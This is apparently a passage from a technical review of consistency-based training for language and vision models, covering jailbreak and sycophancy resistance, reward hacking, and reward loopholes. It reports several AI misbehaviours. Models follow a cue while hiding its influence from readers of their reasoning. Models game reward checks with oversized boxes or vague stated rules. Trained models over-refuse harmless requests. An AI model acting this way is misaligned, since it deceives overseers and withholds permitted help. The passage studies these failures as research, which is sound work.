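Compared with separate votes on the same questions, cross-labelling scored 2.2 points higher on MATH500 but about one point lower on GSM8K. The abstract of *Co-Reward* reports an improvement of 6.8 per cent over ground-truth training on MATH500. This is a relative improvement, equal to 3.2 points, or 16 questions.

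Version I's advantage over ground-truth training more likely comes from also training on the reworded questions than from using guessed labels instead of correct ones. The ground-truth comparison used only the original questions. A fair comparison would use ground-truth training on both sets, since a rewording that preserves the answer can use the same answer key.

All of these methods made the Llama model worse at following instructions. Its score on IFEval, which tests whether responses meet explicit requirements, fell from 57.3 to 48.9 per cent with version I. It also fell to about 47.5 per cent with ground truth, so the decline probably comes from training only on mathematics, not from the consistency reward.

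With Llama trained on DAPO-14k, version I scored 46.0 per cent on MATH500, compared with 42.8 for majority voting and 49.4 for ground truth. Version II reached 49.8. As with Qwen, the slowly updated teacher was more reliable on this training set.

### How much of the gain is answer format

Qwen3-8B-Base initially scored 72.4 per cent on MATH500 but only 27.8 per cent on GSM8K, even though GSM8K is the easier test. The other Qwen models also did worse on GSM8K. Llama, which had already learned to follow instructions, did much better on GSM8K than on MATH500.

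The likely explanation, as with TTRL's large gains on easy questions, is that the Qwen base models often solved a problem but didn't give the answer in a form the scoring program could read. The training prompt asks for the final answer in a box, and a majority-vote reward teaches the model to put it there, because only a readable answer can match the majority answer.

If Qwen3-8B-Base could already solve at least as large a share of GSM8K as of MATH500, it would have lost at least 44.6 points on GSM8K for reasons other than a lack of mathematical ability. Version I raised its GSM8K score by 65.9 points, so by this rough estimate, about two thirds or more of the gain would have come from presenting answers properly.

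Results from rewards that never compare answers support this interpretation. After training on MATH, a reward for low token entropy raised Qwen3-4B-Base's GSM8K accuracy from 26.2 to 88.1 per cent, while version I raised it to 91.3. Most of the gain therefore didn't require agreement between answers. With Llama, the entropy reward raised GSM8K accuracy by half a point, while version I raised it by almost 14 points. The Llama result is better evidence that voting itself can help, although majority voting on the original questions alone produced 13 of those points.

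A developer can measure the format effect before training by scoring the base model's responses twice, once with the strict program and once with a person or another model that looks for the answer anywhere in the text. Showing the model a few examples in the required format gives another baseline. A run with random rewards would help separate the effect of the consistency signal from the effect of training in general.

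### When answers are free text

Two correct explanations rarely use the same words, so a reward for free text needs another way to compare answers. One option is to group answers by meaning. He and colleagues describe EMPO, which samples G answers to one question, sorts them into groups with the same meaning, and gives each answer the reward

r(y) = |C(y)| / G

where |C(y)| is the number of answers in its group. If six of eight answers mean the same thing, each of the six gets 0.75. This is a softer majority vote on a single question, so it doesn't transform the input.

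A retrieval system could use real transformations. Such a system searches a collection of documents and passes what it finds to a language model, which writes the answer. A developer can reword a user's query, run the system on each wording, and reward an answer y for its average similarity to the answers z_1, …, z_M from the other wordings:

r(y) = (1/M) Σ_m sim(y, z_m)

With four wordings and eight answers to each, M is 24. The similarity measure can be word overlap, the cosine between text vectors, or another model's judgement of whether two answers agree.

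Word overlap is easy to compute but can give contradictory answers a higher reward than answers that agree. "The refund period is 30 days" and "The refund period is 60 days" share five of their seven distinct words, an overlap of 0.71. "You can return it within 30 days" agrees with the first answer but shares only two of eleven distinct words with it, an overlap of 0.18. Text vectors handle synonyms better but can still miss a changed number, so the comparison should check facts such as dates and amounts separately. A model can also earn the reward by giving a vague answer, such as "Please check the refund policy", to every wording.

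Rewording a query can also change which documents the search finds. If one wording leads to the refund policy and the other only to a page about delivery, the answers should differ, because only the first has evidence for the 30 days. A similarity reward would push the second answer towards a claim that its documents don't support. The developer can first keep the documents fixed and reword only the question given to the language model, so that any inconsistency comes from the model. Running a separate search for each wording then shows how much inconsistency the search adds.

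### Consistency rewards for judge models

A judge model compares two responses to a query and says which is better, and its judgements can serve as rewards for training other models. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsistRM*, train judges that write a critique before giving a verdict. Let the verdict y be −1 if the judge prefers the first response and +1 if it prefers the second. For each comparison, the judge produces K = 8 rollouts, and training combines their average verdict with the average of the pseudo-labels from earlier in training:

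ŷ = sign(s_now + s_memory)

Suppose five rollouts prefer the first response and three prefer the second. Then s_now = (−5 + 3)/8 = −0.25. If the earlier labels were +1, +1, −1 and +1, s_memory is 0.5. The sum is 0.25, so the pseudo-label is +1, which favors the second response even though most current rollouts prefer the first. A rollout gets a reward of 1 for matching the label and −1 for contradicting it. If the sum is 0, every valid rollout gets 0. Output in the wrong format gets −5.

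The memory slows changes in the labels, much like the teacher in version II of Co-rewarding, but it can also preserve early mistakes. If all earlier labels are +1, s_memory is 1, and even eight verdicts of −1 bring the sum only to 0, so the judge can't reverse the label in a single step.

ConsistRM also compares the critiques. A separate model turns each critique into a vector. The critiques most similar to the others receive a bonus of 0.1 if their verdict matches the pseudo-label. When Liang and colleagues instead gave a bonus to the less similar half, a 4-billion-parameter judge's average accuracy on two benchmarks fell from 68.2 to 65.8 per cent.

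These are the averages over five benchmarks for Qwen3-8B:

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 70.9% |
| Majority vote | 71.7% |
| Human labels, reinforcement learning | 72.5% |
| ConsistRM | 73.5% |
| ConsistRM without the memory | 70.4% |
| ConsistRM without the current vote | 72.3% |

Without the current vote, the formula keeps the first label for every comparison. The judge still improved by 1.4 points, more than half of the gain, with these fixed labels from the starting model. Wrong labels also did little measurable harm. When Liang and colleagues removed the comparisons whose pseudo-label contradicted the human label and trained again, the average fell from 73.5 to 73.3 per cent.

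The paper describes the method as free of human annotation, but the researchers used human labels to select the training data. They removed every comparison on which all eight rollouts from the starting model matched the human verdict. This filter probably had only a small effect on the result, because the rewards used no labels and unanimous verdicts would have contributed little to training. But a developer without labels could not apply the same filter, because it keeps comparisons on which the judge is unanimously wrong, and only labels can distinguish these from the ones it removes.

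During training, ConsistRM compares repeated verdicts on the same two responses in the same order, so it doesn't transform the input. Liang and colleagues swapped the responses only in evaluation, counting a verdict as correct if the judge chose the better response in both orders. By this measure, the 4-billion-parameter judge's score on RewardBench, a standard test of such judges, rose from 69.7 to 74.2 per cent with ConsistRM and to 71.4 per cent with reinforcement learning on human labels.

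A developer could train on the swap directly. Exchanging the two responses should reverse the sign of the verdict, so this is a case of equivariance. If v_swap is the majority verdict after the swap, the reward is

r_j = 1[y_j = −v_swap]

A judge that always prefers the first response would earn nothing from this reward, but it could earn the full reward for its verdicts in ConsistRM because it gives the same verdict every time.

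## Training a model to ignore irrelevant cues in the prompt

Extra text in a prompt can change a model's answer without changing the question. When a user adds "I think the answer is B", many language models become more likely to choose B, even though the correct option is the same. This is an example of sycophancy. A *jailbreak* exploits a similar weakness. A model that refuses a dangerous request may comply when the same request is placed inside a role-play or a piece of fiction. In both cases the added text is an irrelevant cue, so the response should be invariant to it.

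The developer usually has reason to trust the model's response to the *clean* prompt, which lacks the irrelevant cue, more than its response to the *wrapped* prompt, which includes it. The clean response can therefore serve as a fixed reference, and training only has to change the response to the wrapped prompt. Rewordings of a word problem are different because nobody knows in advance which wording the model will answer better.

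### Matching the response

Bias-augmented Consistency Training (BCT), which Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, samples a response y to the clean prompt from the starting model, reasoning included. It then fine-tunes the model to produce the same text on the wrapped prompt:

L_BCT(θ) = −E[log π_θ(y | x_wrapped)], with y sampled from π_θ₀(· | x_clean)

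where θ₀ are the starting weights. In multiple-choice questions, the cue points to a randomly chosen option, so it is sometimes correct. If it were always wrong, the model could learn to avoid whatever the user suggests.

Chua and colleagues used BCT to train GPT-3.5-Turbo on 10,000 prompt-response pairs with one kind of cue, a user suggesting an answer. They also trained a control model on its own responses to clean prompts. The table shows how much more often each model chose a particular wrong answer when a cue pointed to it, on question sets not used in training. For "Are you sure?" and response order, it shows how often the model changed its answer.

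| Cue | Before training | Control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| Prompt includes a wrongly labelled example | 36% | 28% | 10% |
| Prompt includes an argument for a wrong answer | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| Order of two responses to compare | 51% | 48% | 49% |
| Average of all eight cues not used in training | 43% | 38% | 27% |

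BCT almost removed the effect of the trained cue and reduced the average effect of the untrained cues by 16 points, compared with 5 points for the control. Training on many paraphrases of the suggestion reduced the effect of the untrained cues by 37 per cent, compared with 20 per cent when the wording was fixed.

The training did not make the model more consistent across rewordings of a question. Its answers to ten paraphrases had an average entropy of 1.01 bits before training and 1.10 after, the same as the control's. A developer who wants a model to ignore irrelevant cues and also answer paraphrases consistently has to train it on both kinds of input.

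Accuracy on questions without cues fell slightly, from 62.9 to 61.5 per cent, and the control's fell to 61.1 per cent. But on tasks that require the model to repeat a user's mistakes, accuracy fell from 52.4 to 45.0 per cent. The model was too invariant on these tasks, where the user's words determine the correct output.

BCT also needs a prompt without the cue. No such prompt exists for response order, since two responses must come in some order.

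### Matching the activations

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, proposed matching the model's internal activations instead of its words. Their method, Activation Consistency Training (ACT), uses the residual stream, the vector at each token position that every layer of the network reads and updates. The loss is

L_ACT(θ) = E_{t,l} ‖h_θ,t,l(x_wrapped) − sg(h_θ₀,t,l(x_clean))‖²

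where h_θ,t,l(x) is that vector at position t after layer l, and sg again treats its argument as fixed. The average runs over all layers but only over the tokens that both prompts share at the end. If the cue comes before the question, these include the whole question. If it comes after, they may include only the markers that close the prompt. The shared tokens are identical, but their activations differ because each position draws on everything before it. Training on all positions made the model unstable.

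An experiment without training suggested that this could work. Irpan and colleagues ran Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, on wrapped prompts while overwriting its activations with those from the clean prompts. The model avoided the user's wrong suggestion 86 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent without overwriting. Overwriting only one middle layer raised the rate to 65 per cent, so the cue's influence was spread over many layers.

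### How a reward would differ

BCT and ACT are supervised losses. The starting model supplies the target, and the gradient passes directly from the mismatch to the weights. A reward version would sample rollouts on the wrapped prompt and give each one

r_i = 1[ans(y_i) = ans(y_clean)]

This reward constrains only the final answer, while BCT also trains the model to reproduce the reasoning and style of the clean response. If the cue is so strong that no rollout reaches the clean answer, every reward is 0 and GRPO provides no learning signal, but BCT still gives the model a complete response to imitate.

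The two also treat uncertainty differently. Averaged over clean responses, the BCT loss equals

KL(π_θ₀(· | x_clean) ‖ π_θ(· | x_wrapped)) + a constant

so it is lowest when the model's whole distribution on the wrapped prompt matches the starting distribution on the clean one. Suppose the model answers Sam's problem with 6 in 70 per cent of clean rollouts and 14 in the rest. A perfect result from BCT is the same 70–30 split on the wrapped prompt. The matching reward, like the one for reworded questions, is highest when the model always gives the more common answer, so it makes the model more certain than it was on the clean prompt.

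### Results on sycophancy and jailbreaks

Irpan and colleagues tested both methods on four open Gemma models and on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model from Google, with its extended reasoning turned off. For sycophancy, they used the benchmark MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice questions. They measured how often each model avoided a wrong answer suggested by the user, and its accuracy when nobody suggested anything. Each cell gives avoidance first and accuracy second:

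| Model | Before training | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% / 61.0% | 61.7% / 61.6% | 64.0% / 58.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% / 76.9% | 80.0% / 78.7% | 82.4% / 77.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% / 65.9% | 74.0% / 66.0% | 73.3% / 66.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% / 81.4% | 79.5% / 82.3% | 80.1% / 83.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% / 90.3% | 89.2% / 89.1% | 86.7% / 87.8% |

On the Gemma models, the methods were about equally effective, raising avoidance by 10 to 15 points. On Gemini, which was much less sycophantic to begin with, BCT raised avoidance by 3.2 points. ACT raised it by 0.7 points, which is within sampling error, and lowered accuracy by 2.5 points.

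For jailbreaks, the researchers kept only training pairs in which the model refused the clean request and answered the wrapped one, between 830 and 1,330 pairs per model. They then measured how often harmful requests succeeded on two test sets, ClearHarm and WildguardTest. To detect excessive caution, they also measured how often the model answered harmless requests that look harmful, from XSTest and WildJailbreak. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash:

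| Training | Attacks that succeed, ClearHarm | Attacks that succeed, WildguardTest | Harmless requests answered, XSTest | Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| BCT | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| ACT | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| Refusals from an older model | 11.2% | 13.9% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

BCT stopped nearly all the ClearHarm attacks, but the model also refused about a quarter of the harmless WildJailbreak requests. With ACT, the model still answered most harmless requests, but far fewer attacks were stopped. The trade-off was milder on Gemma 3 27B, where BCT reduced the success rate of ClearHarm attacks from 76.4 to 11.0 per cent, while the share of harmless WildJailbreak requests answered fell from 97.1 to 89.4 per cent. ACT reduced the attack success rate only to 56.3 per cent, but the model answered no fewer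 requests in either set of harmless requests.

The harmless sets contain only 86 and 105 prompts, all chosen to look suspicious, so these percentages are imprecise and are weak evidence about ordinary use. Irpan and colleagues also left out the usual training examples of harmless requests with helpful answers. They expect that adding these would reduce the unnecessary refusals. A sensible jailbreak training set would also include such requests in wrapped form, because if every clean response is a refusal, the model can lower the BCT loss by refusing anything that resembles a wrapper.

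### Why the model should write its own targets

In consistency training, the developer samples new targets from the current model's responses to clean prompts, so the targets reflect the model's latest rules and abilities. The developer could instead reuse a stored set of good responses, but Irpan and colleagues describe two ways such a set becomes stale. *Specification staleness* arises when the developer changes the rules for how the model should respond and the stored responses still follow the old ones. *Capability staleness* arises when a weaker model wrote the responses, so imitating them makes the new model worse.

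The evidence for capability staleness is strong when the gap between models is large. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on MMLU fell from 90.3 to 66.4 per cent after training on sycophancy examples with answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo, and the model became more sycophantic. After BCT, which uses the model's own answers as targets, its accuracy was 89.1 per cent.

In the jailbreak experiment, the stored refusals came from Gemini 2.0 Flash, only one generation older. Training on them blocked fewer attacks than training on BCT's targets but preserved more answers to harmless requests. General accuracy was nearly the same, at 84.9 per cent compared with 85.4. A recent model's responses may therefore be good enough, though they still need replacing when the rules change.

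### When the clean response is itself at fault

Training towards the clean response preserves whatever the model does on the clean prompt. Suppose a model behaves badly on 40 per cent of wrapped prompts. Perfect matching would lower that rate to 5 per cent if the model behaves badly on 5 per cent of clean prompts, but raise it to 60 per cent if it behaves badly on 60 per cent of them. Irpan and colleagues avoided this problem by removing jailbreak pairs in which the clean response was unsafe.

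Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested what happens to models with known faults. They fine-tuned open models on bad examples to create 108 faulty versions, applied one of seven consistency methods, and measured the fault again. These are the average changes with BCT and ACT, in percentage points, over 20 runs for each combination:

| Fault | BCT | ACT |
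|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Emergent misalignment (broad misbehaviour after narrow bad training) | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Reliance on a misleading correlation | −13.2 | +9.5 |
| Sycophancy | +10.0 | +18.8 |

ACT and BCT greatly reduced reward hacking but made sycophancy worse on average. Sycophancy fell in only 2 of 20 runs with ACT and 7 of 20 with BCT, although the BCT result could be due to chance.

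Africa and Mani attribute the difference between their results and those of Irpan and colleagues to the starting models. Irpan and colleagues' models usually gave sound answers to clean prompts, whereas Africa and Mani's had learned sycophancy so thoroughly that they often showed it on clean prompts too. This explains why consistency training might fail to reduce sycophancy, but it doesn't fully explain why sycophancy increased. Training a model to match its responses to clean prompts could by itself increase sycophancy only if sycophancy were more common on clean prompts than on wrapped ones. Otherwise, the fine-tuning must have had some further effect.

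The other five methods generate several responses, or revise or score one, and then fine-tune the model on the result. Across all seven methods, sycophancy fell in only 25 per cent of 174 runs. As a control, Africa and Mani fine-tuned models on a single self-generated response per prompt, without selection or revision. This also tended to reduce reward hacking, but it lowered sycophancy by only 0.7 points, while revising a draft before training raised it by 7.8. Much of the reduction in reward hacking therefore seems to come from training on self-generated text, and the increase in sycophancy from the extra selection or revision.

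Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training removes faults that vary from prompt to prompt and strengthens stable ones. Their sycophantic models gave formulaic praise, while their reward-hacking models cheated in many different ways. Their evidence is indirect and comes from models with artificially induced faults. The effect also depended on earlier training. In Llama 3.1 models, consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in the base versions but lowered it by only 0.2 points in the instruction-trained versions.

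A developer should therefore have people check a sample of clean responses before training, remove prompts on which the model already misbehaves, and test again after training for other faults as well as the targeted one. On StrongREJECT, a separate test of compliance with harmful requests, scores rose in 489 of 494 runs, from an average of 0.003 to 0.113 on a scale where 1 is the worst.

### Matching a rate instead of a response

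Even a sound clean response can be a flawed training target, because the clean prompt contains no cue for it to mention. BCT therefore makes remarks such as "the user prefers B, but I should check" less likely, even though they could help someone reading the model's reasoning spot the cue's influence. As a result, a model may stop mentioning the cue while still following it.

Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, call this *obfuscation*. Their alternative matches only how often the model shows a chosen behaviour, such as picking the option the user suggested. Let T(y) be 1 if rollout y shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise. Let p be the average of T over N rollouts on the wrapped prompt, and p_ref the average on the clean prompt. Each wrapped rollout receives

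r_i = −(p − p_ref)(T(y_i) − p)

If the model picks the suggested option in 40 per cent of wrapped rollouts and 5 per cent of clean ones, each wrapped rollout that picks it gets a reward of −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and each of the others gets +0.14. When the two rates are equal, every reward is 0. If the wrapped rate drops below the clean one, the signs reverse. The reward therefore pushes the model towards the same rate on both prompts, not towards giving one answer every time. It doesn't directly constrain the reasoning.

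Imran and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and GPT OSS 20B to resist one cue, an argument for a wrong answer, and tested them on that cue and five others. BCT reduced the effect of the trained cue more than rate matching did. On the other cues, the two methods did equally well with Llama, but with GPT OSS only rate matching reduced the average effect. BCT made both models much less likely to mention a cue that had changed their answer. Rate matching largely preserved these mentions, but GPT OSS mentioned the trained cue less often, which shows that a reward on answers alone can still affect the reasoning behind them.

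Measuring rates takes many rollouts. Imran and colleagues used only 64 questions, but they needed 128 rollouts on each of two prompts per question, or 16,384 in total. BCT used 2,048 clean responses and the same number of ordinary instruction examples.

Rate matching can also work without a clean prompt. The developer can set p_ref to the average rate over all views, which moves each view's rate towards that average. To correct a preference for the first of two responses, for example, T could record whether the model prefers response A, and p_ref could be the average rate over both orders. p_ref comes from the current model and can change during training, so Imran and colleagues offer an optional second reward that keeps it near its starting value.

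### Choosing whether the behaviour or its description changes

A model can also be inconsistent with its own description of what it does. It may state that it refuses requests involving discrimination, then comply with one. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, apply the idea of a general consistency function φ to such pairs. The model answers a request x with y, and separately answers a question x_meta about its behaviour with a description y_meta. A higher φ means that the two fit together better. The gradient of its expected value is

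∇E[φ] = E[(∇ log π(y | x) + ∇ log π(y_meta | x_meta)) φ]

The term with y changes the behaviour, and the term with y_meta changes the description. Training can weight them by λ and 1 − λ. With λ = 1, training targets only the behaviour and uses the description as the reference, while λ = 0 reverses these roles. Because both outputs come from the same weights, the researchers add a KL penalty to limit drift in the reference.

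The first experiment used descriptions that a program could score. A model learned to produce flips of 100 imaginary coins, each with its own probability of heads, and to state that probability for 50 of them. For 40 others, Self-CTRL rewarded stated probabilities that made the model's own flips likely. On the remaining ten coins, R² between stated and actual frequencies (1 is an exact match) rose from 0.24 to 0.64. A model trained on the true probabilities of the other 90 coins reached 0.62.

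The second test used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and safety-related requests. Llama, prompted to judge from several ethical viewpoints, also scored whether each response followed the stated rule. Gemini then read the rules and wrote requests that Llama should refuse if the rules were accurate. Gemini also predicted Llama's responses to other requests, both with and without access to the rules. The gain in predictability is (A_with − A_without)/(1 − A_without), where A_with and A_without are Gemini's accuracy with and without the rules.

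| What training changed | Successful attacks on HarmBench | Expected refusals that occurred | Gain in predictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15.0% | 36% | −0.09 |
| Description | Below 15% | 92% | 0.81 |
| Both | 3.5% | 91% | 0.66 |
| Behaviour | 0.5% | 62% | −0.29 |

Changing the behaviour made the model safest, but it also raised refusals of non-toxic requests from 1 to 10 per cent, and Gemini's predictions were worse with the model's stated rules than with no rules. Changing the description made the rules far more useful for prediction and had little effect on the model's behaviour.

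One example shows why it matters whether training targets the model's behaviour or its description of its rule. A user asks the model to read university applications and flag minority candidates who might struggle with the programme's "traditional values". The original model agrees to help, even though its rule prohibits promoting discrimination. After behaviour training the model refuses, while after description training it still helps but its rule now prohibits only extreme content such as recipes for explosives. The consistency score rises from 0 to 1 in both cases. The narrower rule shows an auditor how little the model refuses, but the model's conduct has not improved.

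A model can also score well by stating a rule too vague to break. Pres and colleagues found that models often gave "be safe" as the rule for every situation, so they asked for specific conditions in each description and penalised refusals that the stated rule did not require. The training requests also have to include some that the model refuses and some that it answers. Qwen3-8B refused almost no requests, so a vague rule could score as well as a precise one.

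## Rewards from transformed images

A program that flips or crops a picture can calculate where every point ends up. Venkatraman and colleagues based a reward on this calculation in VISE (Visual Invariance Self-Evolution), which trains a vision-language model on pictures without labels or questions. They took 4,000 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and discarded the captions and object labels.

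At each training step, the model picks a prominent object in a photograph, describes it in a few words, such as "the largest tree", and draws a box around it. A program then randomly chooses whether to mirror the photograph, crop it slightly and enlarge the rest to the original size, or apply an affine change, here a rotation of up to 10 degrees with a little scaling and shifting. The model draws a box for the same description on the changed photograph. The program also applies the change to the four corners of the first box and takes the smallest upright box around them. The second box should match this *projected* box.

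The reward uses generalised intersection over union (GIoU) to compare the two. Let A and B be boxes, |A| the area of A, and C the smallest upright box that contains both. Then

IoU(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

GIoU(A, B) = IoU(A, B) − (|C| − |A ∪ B|) / |C|

R_geo = (GIoU + 1) / 2

IoU is 0 for any two boxes that don't overlap, however far apart they are. GIoU subtracts a term that grows with the empty space in C, so it falls towards −1 as the boxes move apart.

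Suppose the model's first box has its left, top, right and bottom edges at (200, 300, 400, 600) on a 1000 by 1000 grid. A mirror flip moves it to (600, 300, 800, 600). If the model's box on the flipped image is (620, 310, 820, 600), the overlap is 180 × 290 = 52,200. The boxes have areas of 60,000 and 58,000, so their union covers 65,800 and the IoU is 0.793. C, the smallest box enclosing both, has an area of 66,000, of which 200 lies outside the union. GIoU is therefore about 0.79 and the reward about 0.90. If the model instead repeats its first box on the flipped image, a third of C is empty, GIoU is −0.33 and the reward is still 0.33.

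Rotation makes the target less exact. If an upright oval object fills the first box and the image rotates by 10 degrees, the projected box has to contain the rotated corners of the first box, which makes it about a third larger than a box that fits the oval. A second box that fits the oval perfectly therefore gets a reward of only 0.87.

### A box around the whole picture

A box around the whole picture gets the full reward of 1 under a flip. After a crop or rotation, the projected corners of that box fall outside the picture. If the program trims the projected box to the frame, the reward is also 1. Without trimming, the reward is 0.82 for a crop to 80 per cent of the width and height, and 0.87 for a 10-degree rotation of a square picture, the same as for the perfect box around the oval.

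Venkatraman and colleagues recognised that large, stable boxes could earn this reward, R_geo, so they added a second, R_sem. A program blurs the part of the original photograph inside the first box. The model then answers whether the described object is clearly visible in each image. R_sem is 1 if it answers yes for the original and no for the blurred version, and 0 otherwise. The total reward is 0.5 R_geo + 0.5 R_sem.

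A stable box in the wrong place doesn't earn the second reward. If the model boxes a patch of sky instead of a car, the car stays visible after the blur and R_sem is 0. But a box that is too large can still earn it. Blurring the whole picture also hides the car, so a box around the whole picture can earn both rewards. Some very large objects may remain recognisable through the blur, and then the box would not earn the second reward.

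A yes followed by a no is also ambiguous, because the model is prompted to answer no if the object is too blurred, so the no may be due to the blur itself. Training doesn't reward these answers directly, because the update includes only the probability of the first box. This makes it harder for the model to learn to call every blurred picture empty, but not impossible, since the same weights produce all its outputs.

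A developer could test for oversized boxes by blurring the boxed area and asking about a second object that should lie outside it. If the box covers the whole picture, the blur will hide that object too. The developer could also track average box size. Venkatraman and colleagues report neither box sizes nor accuracy on a localisation test, so their results don't show whether VISE's boxes grew.

The update uses REINFORCE, a simpler relative of GRPO. It samples one box per photograph and subtracts a running average of the rewards on recent photographs. With an average of 0.70, the box in the flip example gets an advantage of about 0.25 if it passes the blur test and −0.25 if it fails. Because the average covers different photographs, easy objects tend to produce positive advantages and hard ones negative. GRPO avoids this by comparing several rollouts on the same input. According to the paper,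 failed boxes have an advantage near zero, but this is true only when the average reward is also low. With the average at 0.70, a box that scores 0.33 on geometry and 0 on visibility gets an advantage of −0.53.

### What the caption scores measure

The main results come from captioning, a task that VISE never trains directly. CIDEr compares the words and short phrases in a caption with those in captions written by people, giving rarer phrases more weight. METEOR also measures overlap but gives credit for synonyms. CHAIR-I measures object hallucination as the share of objects mentioned in captions that are absent from the picture. These are the results on COCO for four sizes of Qwen3-VL, before and after training:

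| Model size | CIDEr | METEOR | Hallucinated objects (CHAIR-I) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 21.54 → 38.39 | 26.31 → 27.42 | 13.2% → 8.2% |
| 4 billion | 27.35 → 39.65 | 26.20 → 29.52 | 12.9% → 11.9% |
| 8 billion | 29.01 → 38.49 | 27.25 → 28.93 | 11.2% → 10.8% |
| 32 billion | 33.45 → 42.17 | 29.72 → 31.02 | 10.9% → 10.4% |

CIDEr rose by 16.85 points for the smallest model, but much of this gain could come from style. COCO's human captions are short, plain sentences, and a long, accurate description shares few phrases with them. The common version, CIDEr-D, also penalises differences in length by multiplying each match by exp(−d²/72) when the two captions differ by d words. A caption 12 words too long therefore gets only 14 per cent of the credit for each match.

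Several published figures suggest that much of the gain came from caption style. For the smallest model, CIDEr rose by more than 75 per cent, while METEOR rose by only 1.1 points. After training, that model had a higher CIDEr score than the untrained 32-billion-parameter model, yet it scored 40.7 per cent on MMMU, a set of exam questions with pictures, compared with 59.5 per cent for the larger model. Venkatraman and colleagues do not report caption lengths. Comparing them, and asking the original model for one short sentence per picture, would show how much of the gain a change of prompt could produce.

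Other tests suggest a smaller but genuine improvement. The smallest model's score on CaptionQA, which tests how useful a caption is for answering questions about the picture, rose from 77.0 to 79.2. Its captions contained fewer hallucinations but still mentioned about 72 per cent of the objects actually present, so it didn't reduce errors just by mentioning less. Its scores also rose on all 12 question-answering benchmarks, by an average of 1.7 points.

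Hallucination fell by 5.0 points for the smallest model, but only by 1.0, 0.4 and 0.4 points for the others. Three models from other families, with 8 to 12 billion parameters, improved by about 0.3 points each. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen model was run with three random seeds. Its gain in CIDEr was far larger than the variation between seeds, but its 0.4-point gain on POPE, a set of yes-no questions about which objects are present, was smaller than that variation.

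### Which parts of the reward mattered

When random rewards between 0 and 1 replaced the real ones, the smallest model's CIDEr score was 21.38, slightly below its starting score, so the photographs and the update procedure alone don't explain the gain. But this control doesn't show whether the gain came from better vision or a change in style, because random rewards don't push the model consistently in any direction. A systematic reward unrelated to the picture's content would be a stronger control.

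The blur test produced most of the improvement:

| Training of the 2-billion-parameter model | CIDEr | Hallucinated objects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.54 | 13.2% |
| R_geo only | 26.37 | 11.9% |
| R_sem only | 35.53 | 9.1% |
| Both | 38.39 | 8.2% |

Venkatraman and colleagues also tested each type of geometric change separately. The CIDEr score was 36.84 with only affine changes, 36.14 with only crops and 33.84 with only flips. These runs must have kept the blur test, since using all three changes without it gave only 26.37. The blur test alone gave 35.53, so adding a reward based only on flips seems to have lowered the score by 1.7 points. One possible reason is the whole-picture loophole, which is most exact under a flip. Another is that VISE's prompt doesn't forbid descriptions such as "the chair on the left", which refer to a different chair in the mirror image. No experiment separates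 these explanations, and the difference could partly be due to chance.

Affine transformations with rotations of up to 20 degrees gave 31.84, worse than the blur test alone. The researchers attribute this to faulty boxes at the image's edge. The loose projected boxes described earlier may also contribute, since a perfect box around the oval would score only 0.81 at 20 degrees.

The strength of the blur also mattered. The standard Gaussian blur, with a width of 25 pixels, gave 38.39. A width of 15 gave 34.82, probably because objects often remained visible, and a width of 80 gave 35.24. Filling the box with black gave 33.41, and filling it with random noise gave 30.41. A black rectangle is obvious whatever it covers, so the model can answer no without checking for the object.

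EvoLMM, an earlier method that rewards agreement among a model's answers to its own questions, raised the smallest model's score on ScienceQA by 3.6 points but lowered its score on OK-VQA, which asks about everyday photographs, by 2.7 points and its COCO CIDEr score by 0.7. VISE raised all three scores. These results fit the argument that agreement alone doesn't make a model use the image, but EvoLMM used mathematical and scientific images for training, so the reward isn't the only difference between the methods.

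### Paying for agreement only when both answers are correct

Zou, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency as Inductive Bias*, combine transformed pictures with an answer key in ConsistRoll, a change to GRPO. For each question about a picture, the model produces two rollouts on the original picture and two on a rotated copy. The program pairs them and gives each rollout

r = 1[its answer is correct] + λ 1[both answers in the pair are correct and agree]

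with λ = 0.5. If each question has one correct answer in a standard form, two correct answers always agree, so the bonus simply rewards being right on both views.

GRPO then compares all four rollouts in one group. Suppose both answers to the original picture are right, but only the first answer to the rotated picture is. The first pair gets rewards of 1.5 and 1.5, and the second gets 1 and 0. The mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.61, so the advantages are 0.82 and 0.82 for the first pair and 0 and −1.63 for the second. The two correct rollouts on the original picture get different advantages only because one was paired with a correct rollout and the other with an incorrect one. The pairing is arbitrary, so this adds some noise to each update.

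The effect is clearer on average. If p_0 and p_1 are the probabilities of a correct answer on the two views, training maximises

(p_0 + p_1)/2 + λ p_0 p_1

The derivative of the expected reward with respect to p_0 is 1/2 + λ p_1. Suppose λ = 0.5 and the model is right 90 per cent of the time on the original picture and 30 per cent on the rotated one. The expected reward then rises by 0.95 per unit of accuracy gained on the rotated picture and 0.65 on the original, so the bonus puts more weight on the weaker view. With ordinary augmentation, both rates would be 0.5.

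Pooling the views also helps when the model gets every answer right on the original image and every answer wrong on the transformed copy. In separate groups, all the advantages would be 0, but in one group they are +1 and −1. This benefit does not depend on the bonus.

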